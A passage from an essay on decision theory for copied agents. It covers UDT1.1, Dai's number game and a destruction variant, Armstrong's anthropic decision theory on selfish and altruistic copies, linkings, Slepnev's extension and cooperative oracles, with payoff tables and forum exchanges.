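If both copies ignored their estimates and took the first winning map on the list, their expected payoff would be $11. Following the estimates would be better only if they were right more than about 96 per cent of the time.

Diffractor proposes a standard that these copies fail. In any plannable situation, an agent's extra thinking should not leave it worse off than an action fixed in advance on plannable information alone. He claims a partial result for UDT1.01. For any way of reacting to unplanned information, mixing in a little UDT1.01 at one plannable observation is at least as good as mixing in a little of any other algorithm there. He calls the assumptions behind the proof concerningly strong. The result also covers only small changes at one observation at a time, so it doesn't show that copies with different estimates will settle on the same map.

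### When the copies want different things

In Dai's game, both copies receive the same amount, so a copy's number doesn't affect which outcome it should want. *Functional Side Effects* proposes a variant in which it does, because copy 1 will be destroyed if the letters match and copy 2 will be destroyed if they differ.

| Map | Output on 1 | Output on 2 | Who survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **f₁** | A | A | Copy 2 |
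| **f₂** | B | B | Copy 2 |
| **f₃** | A | B | Copy 1 |
| **f₄** | B | A | Copy 1 |

No input-output map serves both copies' interests. The author said that he would choose at random, so that his other copy could not take advantage of him. If copy 1 picks A with probability ½ + *s* and copy 2 with probability ½ + *t*, copy 1 survives with probability ½ − 2*st* and copy 2 with probability ½ + 2*st*, so a copy that tosses a fair coin has an even chance of surviving whatever the other does. If copy 1 leans towards A instead, copy 2 can lower copy 1's chance below one half by always picking A.

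UDT1.1 gives poor guidance here. An agent that wants as many copies as possible to survive ranks all four maps equally, because exactly one copy survives under each. An agent that cares only about itself and hasn't looked at its number also ranks them equally, because it has a one-half chance of survival under each. Both agents therefore choose f₁, the first map on the list. The copy that then reads a "1" is certain to be destroyed if it follows f₁, but it could save itself by picking B.

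It doesn't help either if the copies read their numbers before choosing. Copy 1 would favour f₃ and pick A, while copy 2 would favour f₁ and also pick A, so copy 1 would not survive, though it expected to. If copy 1 foresees this, it switches to B, copy 2 foresees the switch and switches too, and they never settle on definite letters. Tossing fair coins is the only rule that both copies would still be willing to follow after reading their numbers. It is also no worse than any other rule beforehand, since an agent that doesn't know its number has a one-half chance of surviving however the copies play.

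### Selfish and selfless copies

The central question in Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017) is how much copies care about each other. The theory covers what an agent should do when it doesn't know which of several copies it is, or how many there are. In one case, a machine tosses a fair coin and creates one copy if it lands heads or two if it lands tails, in identical rooms. Each copy can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Armstrong asks for the highest price *x* a copy should pay, without first asking what probability it should assign to tails when it wakes up.

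| What the copy cares about | Value of buying at price *x* | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| **Total money of all copies** | ½(−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*) | £2/3 |
| **Average money per copy** | ½(−*x*) + ½(1 − *x*) | £1/2 |
| **Itself, as one particular body** | ¼(−*x*) + ¼ × 0 + ½(1 − *x*) | £2/3 |
| **Itself, or whichever copy exists after heads** | ½(−*x*) + ½(1 − *x*) | £1/2 |

Two of the rows describe selfish copies, which differ in how they treat the case where the coin lands heads and the machine creates the other possible body. One gives that body's loss no weight. The other counts the loss as its own, because the single copy would be mentally the same in either body. Armstrong concludes that selfishness is harder to define than altruism.

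He also warns that identical copies may not want the same things. Two nationalists may both believe "my country right or wrong" and still oppose each other, because "my" refers to a different country for each. Two copies that both want "everything for me" conflict in the same way.

In a footnote Armstrong remarks that one of his selfish agents behaves as if it were unsure, fifty-fifty, whether its copy is a partner or an enemy. The same idea works for two copies with payoffs u₁ and u₂:

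u₁ = ½(u₁ + u₂) + ½(u₁ − u₂).

Copy 1's payoff is half the copies' total payoff plus half its advantage over copy 2. In Dai's game the copies always get the same payoff, so their interests coincide and it doesn't matter whether they are selfish. In the destruction variant exactly one copy always survives, so the total is fixed and their interests are opposed. Most other games would combine common interest and conflict.

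Dai asked Armstrong what a selfish copy should do on learning which room it is in. Suppose the ticket now pays $1 after heads, and the machine puts the only copy in Room 1 if the coin lands heads. Before learning her room, a selfish copy considers a plan to buy if she is in Room 1. At a price of *x*, she gains 1 − *x* after heads, and after tails she has only a half chance of being the one who pays, so she favours the plan up to a price of 2/3. Once she knows that she is in Room 1, she is sure to be the one who pays after tails, so she will pay at most 1/2. According to Armstrong, learning her room changes her utility as well as her information, since she no longer averages over the two people she might have been.

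The forum exchange considered whether a copy that has seen its number should go on caring about the other copy. The argument from *Functional Side Effects* was that a copy whose preferences have changed on seeing its number cannot and should not just forget the number, unless an earlier commitment forces it to. McAllister answered that an agent that expects its preferences to change should make its important decisions first, because a later self with other preferences may work against it. The reply to McAllister was that the two positions did not seem to disagree substantially.

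In a comment on his post *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai gives a case that favours McAllister. An egoist is about to be copied, and one of the copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Beforehand the egoist prefers the two units, since he is as likely to receive them as to be the one who chooses. Afterwards the choosing copy prefers the single unit. The egoist would therefore want to change himself before the copying. In the destruction variant, no arrangement made in advance improves anybody's chances, so this argument for caring does not apply.

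The post itself describes three ways of building a selfish agent:

- The agent's utility depends on its own perceptions.
- The agent has a fixed utility function that contains a detailed description of the agent itself.
- The agent begins by caring about everyone and, with each observation, stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

Under the last design, a copy that reads "1" stops caring about the copy that reads "2", so the two can come into conflict. Dai notes that this agent, like the one that values its own perceptions, refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging and would want to change itself. An agent with a fixed description of itself has no such reason to change, but Dai doubts that people are like that, because nobody is born with a detailed description of himself in his brain.

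Dai has also pointed out that an updateless agent may value its copies unequally, as long as its values don't change with what it observes. If the agent had always cared more about whichever copy holds the 1, both copies in the destruction variant would carry out f₃, and copy 2 would go along with its own destruction. UDT1.1 requires the copies to agree about values, but those values don't have to be fair to each copy or include affection between them.

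In 2023, Dai still listed this problem as open in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. He wrote that UDT avoids it by assuming that the agent has no "for me" values, though people seem to have them. One reply argued that it is always sensible to commit in advance to caring about one's copies, and that not doing so is irrational, much like valuing the near future too highly. This is a good argument for committing before the copying, but a selfish copy that wakes up without having made the commitment can say that it has no reason to honour one now.

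### Agents with different code

Armstrong's theory tries to cover more than identical copies. He defines a *linking* as a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could make, such as "both will decide alike". A linking is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. An agent that follows his theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, and then chooses what is best given that linking. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents who believe they will decide alike both cooperate, so the belief is true. If they believe they will decide differently, both defect, so the belief is false.

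The definition is less helpful at first in Dai's game. If both copies believe "we will match," each expects nothing from either letter and takes A by the usual tie-breaking rule, so the linking is self-confirming but earns them nothing. If both believe "we will differ," both pick A, so the linking is false. A more specific linking, "copy 1 picks A and copy 2 picks B," also restricts their joint decisions, and it comes true if both believe it. Armstrong acknowledges that several self-confirming linkings may exist and that some may be better for everyone. An agent that looks for the best one is choosing an input-output map, so his theory can accommodate UDT1.1's solution, although his examples don't require it.

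Linkings weaken as the agents become less alike. In another of Armstrong's examples, the copies care only about a common cause, but each has an even chance of valuing the coupon at 5 pence more than its face value. They can still rely on deciding alike when the price is below £2/3 or more than 5 pence above it. Between those prices, the belief that they will decide alike is no longer self-confirming. Armstrong adds that agents who differ may disagree about who should get most of the gains. His theory is incomplete without an agreed way to divide the gains, a problem he leaves aside.

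Dai introduced UDT1.1 only for agents with the same source code and preferences. Forum members had hoped that agents with different code and preferences could reach a good and fair outcome if each pursued its own preferences and took logical dependence into account. Dai suggested that this may be impossible, since considering logical dependence does not always produce a good outcome even for one agent and its copies.

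The argument has some force, because differing agents have every difficulty that copies have, plus a conflict of interest. But it assumes that the number game reveals a limit of logical dependence itself. Nesov thought the game showed only that nobody yet understands mathematical intuition. If he was right, a better theory of mathematical intuition might help in both cases.

Dai's alternative was to solve the problem from the top down, as Slepnev had been trying to do. Someone would specify a fair way to merge the agents' preferences, and also find a way to get the agents to join. An unequal version of the number game shows what each part involves. Matching letters still pay nothing, and the winning maps pay as follows:

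| Map | Copy 1 gets | Copy 2 gets | Total | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A on 1, B on 2** | $12 | $8 | $20 | $8 |
| **B on 1, A on 2** | $6 | $20 | $26 | $6 |

If each copy does its part in the map that pays it most, both pick A and get nothing. They avoid this if they merge their preferences into one, but the merging rule determines who gains. Adding the payments favours "B on 1, A on 2", while giving priority to the worse-off copy favours "A on 1, B on 2". Copies that choose before they know their numbers have a reason to add the payments, since each then expects $13 from the first map and $10 from the second, but two strangers who have always known their roles do not have this reason.

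Agents can do well by sharing a decision theory and still leave an outsider no reason to adopt it. Dai's 2023 list includes a puzzle about a population made up mostly of TDT or UDT agents, with a few causal decision theorists whom nobody can identify. Random pairs play a Prisoner's Dilemma once. Suppose there are only three players, two of whom follow TDT, and the payoffs are those of the twins' game from the beginning. A TDT player who cooperates has an even chance of meeting the other TDT player, so she expects $500,000, compared with $1,000 if both TDT players defect. They therefore cooperate, and the causal theorist, who always meets one of them, gets $1,001,000. He would get $1,000,000 if he adopted TDT too, so he has no reason to change.

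Slepnev's own extension avoids bargaining by covering only groups that can jointly secure the best possible result for every member. In the stag hunt, for example, two hunters each get 4 if both hunt the stag, a lone stag hunter gets 0, and anyone who hunts hares gets 3. The hunters' utilities differ in general, but they have the same favourite outcome, so under this rule they both hunt the stag. The rule doesn't apply to the unequal number game, because the copies have different favourite outcomes.

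A reflective oracle, Demski's suggested source of accurate beliefs, can often give more than one consistent set of answers. *Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant 2017), which presents joint work with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon, proposes a way to choose among them. For example, if two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma each cooperate with exactly the probability that the other does, any probability is consistent. A cooperative oracle picks the answers under which both cooperate, because no other consistent answers are better for one player without being worse for the other.

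An oracle that tried to satisfy every possible program would be useless, since for any program there is another that has the opposite goal. The oracle therefore considers only the programs on which the computation depends. One program counts as depending on another if the first queries the oracle about the second, directly or through other programs. *Cooperative Oracles* calls this notion of dependence clunky.

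The oracle chooses only among consistent outcomes and can't change what the players' programs do. If the players maximise their own expected utility, the consistent outcomes are the Nash equilibria. In the unequal number game, these are the two winning maps and a random equilibrium worth $4 to copy 1 and about $5.71 to copy 2. The oracle excludes the random equilibrium and may choose either map. If the guard and the inmate each count only their own payoff, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, so the oracle reports it.

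| Proposal | Unequal number game | Stag hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma | Destruction variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Merging by adding payoffs** | B on 1, A on 2 | Both hunt the stag | Both cooperate | All maps tie |
| **Slepnev's extension** | No advice | Both hunt the stag | No advice | No advice |
| **Cooperative oracle, selfish maximisers** | Either winning map | Both hunt the stag | Both defect | Each tosses a fair coin |

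Garrabrant liked that the oracles let each player say what it considers fair and leave the rest to the oracle, though he regarded the question of what is fair to oneself as wide open. Diffractor continued the work and tried the idea on an offer to split $100. The responder thinks an even split is fair and rejects any offer *x* below $50 with probability (50 − *x*)/(100 − *x*). The proposer's expected payoff is then $50 for any such offer, so he gains nothing by being greedy. If he honestly believes a 60–40 split in his favor is fair and offers her $40, she rejects it with probability 1/6. He then expects $50 and she expects $33.33, so their disagreement loses them only part of the $100 on average.

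The oracle is an idealisation that no ordinary computer can run. *Distributed Cooperation* reports a procedure that finds a similar equilibrium in an ordinary finite game. Garrabrant stopped his series because a co-author was turning it into a formal paper. When a reader later asked in the comments whether the paper existed, Garrabrant replied that he didn't intend to return to the subject.

A reply to Dai's 2023 post describes agents that bargain by each demanding the best payoff it could get, then slowly lowering its demand until some group of players can guarantee what its members ask. Two sufficiently similar agents would reach a Pareto-efficient outcome, but dissimilar ones might not, and in a Prisoner's Dilemma they could both defect. In the unequal number game, the copy that lowered its demand faster would probably get the map it likes less. The speed depends partly on the agents'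 prior beliefs, which the commenter regards as subjective. Dai answered that he would find the solution pretty unsatisfying if the choice of prior turned out to be arbitrary.
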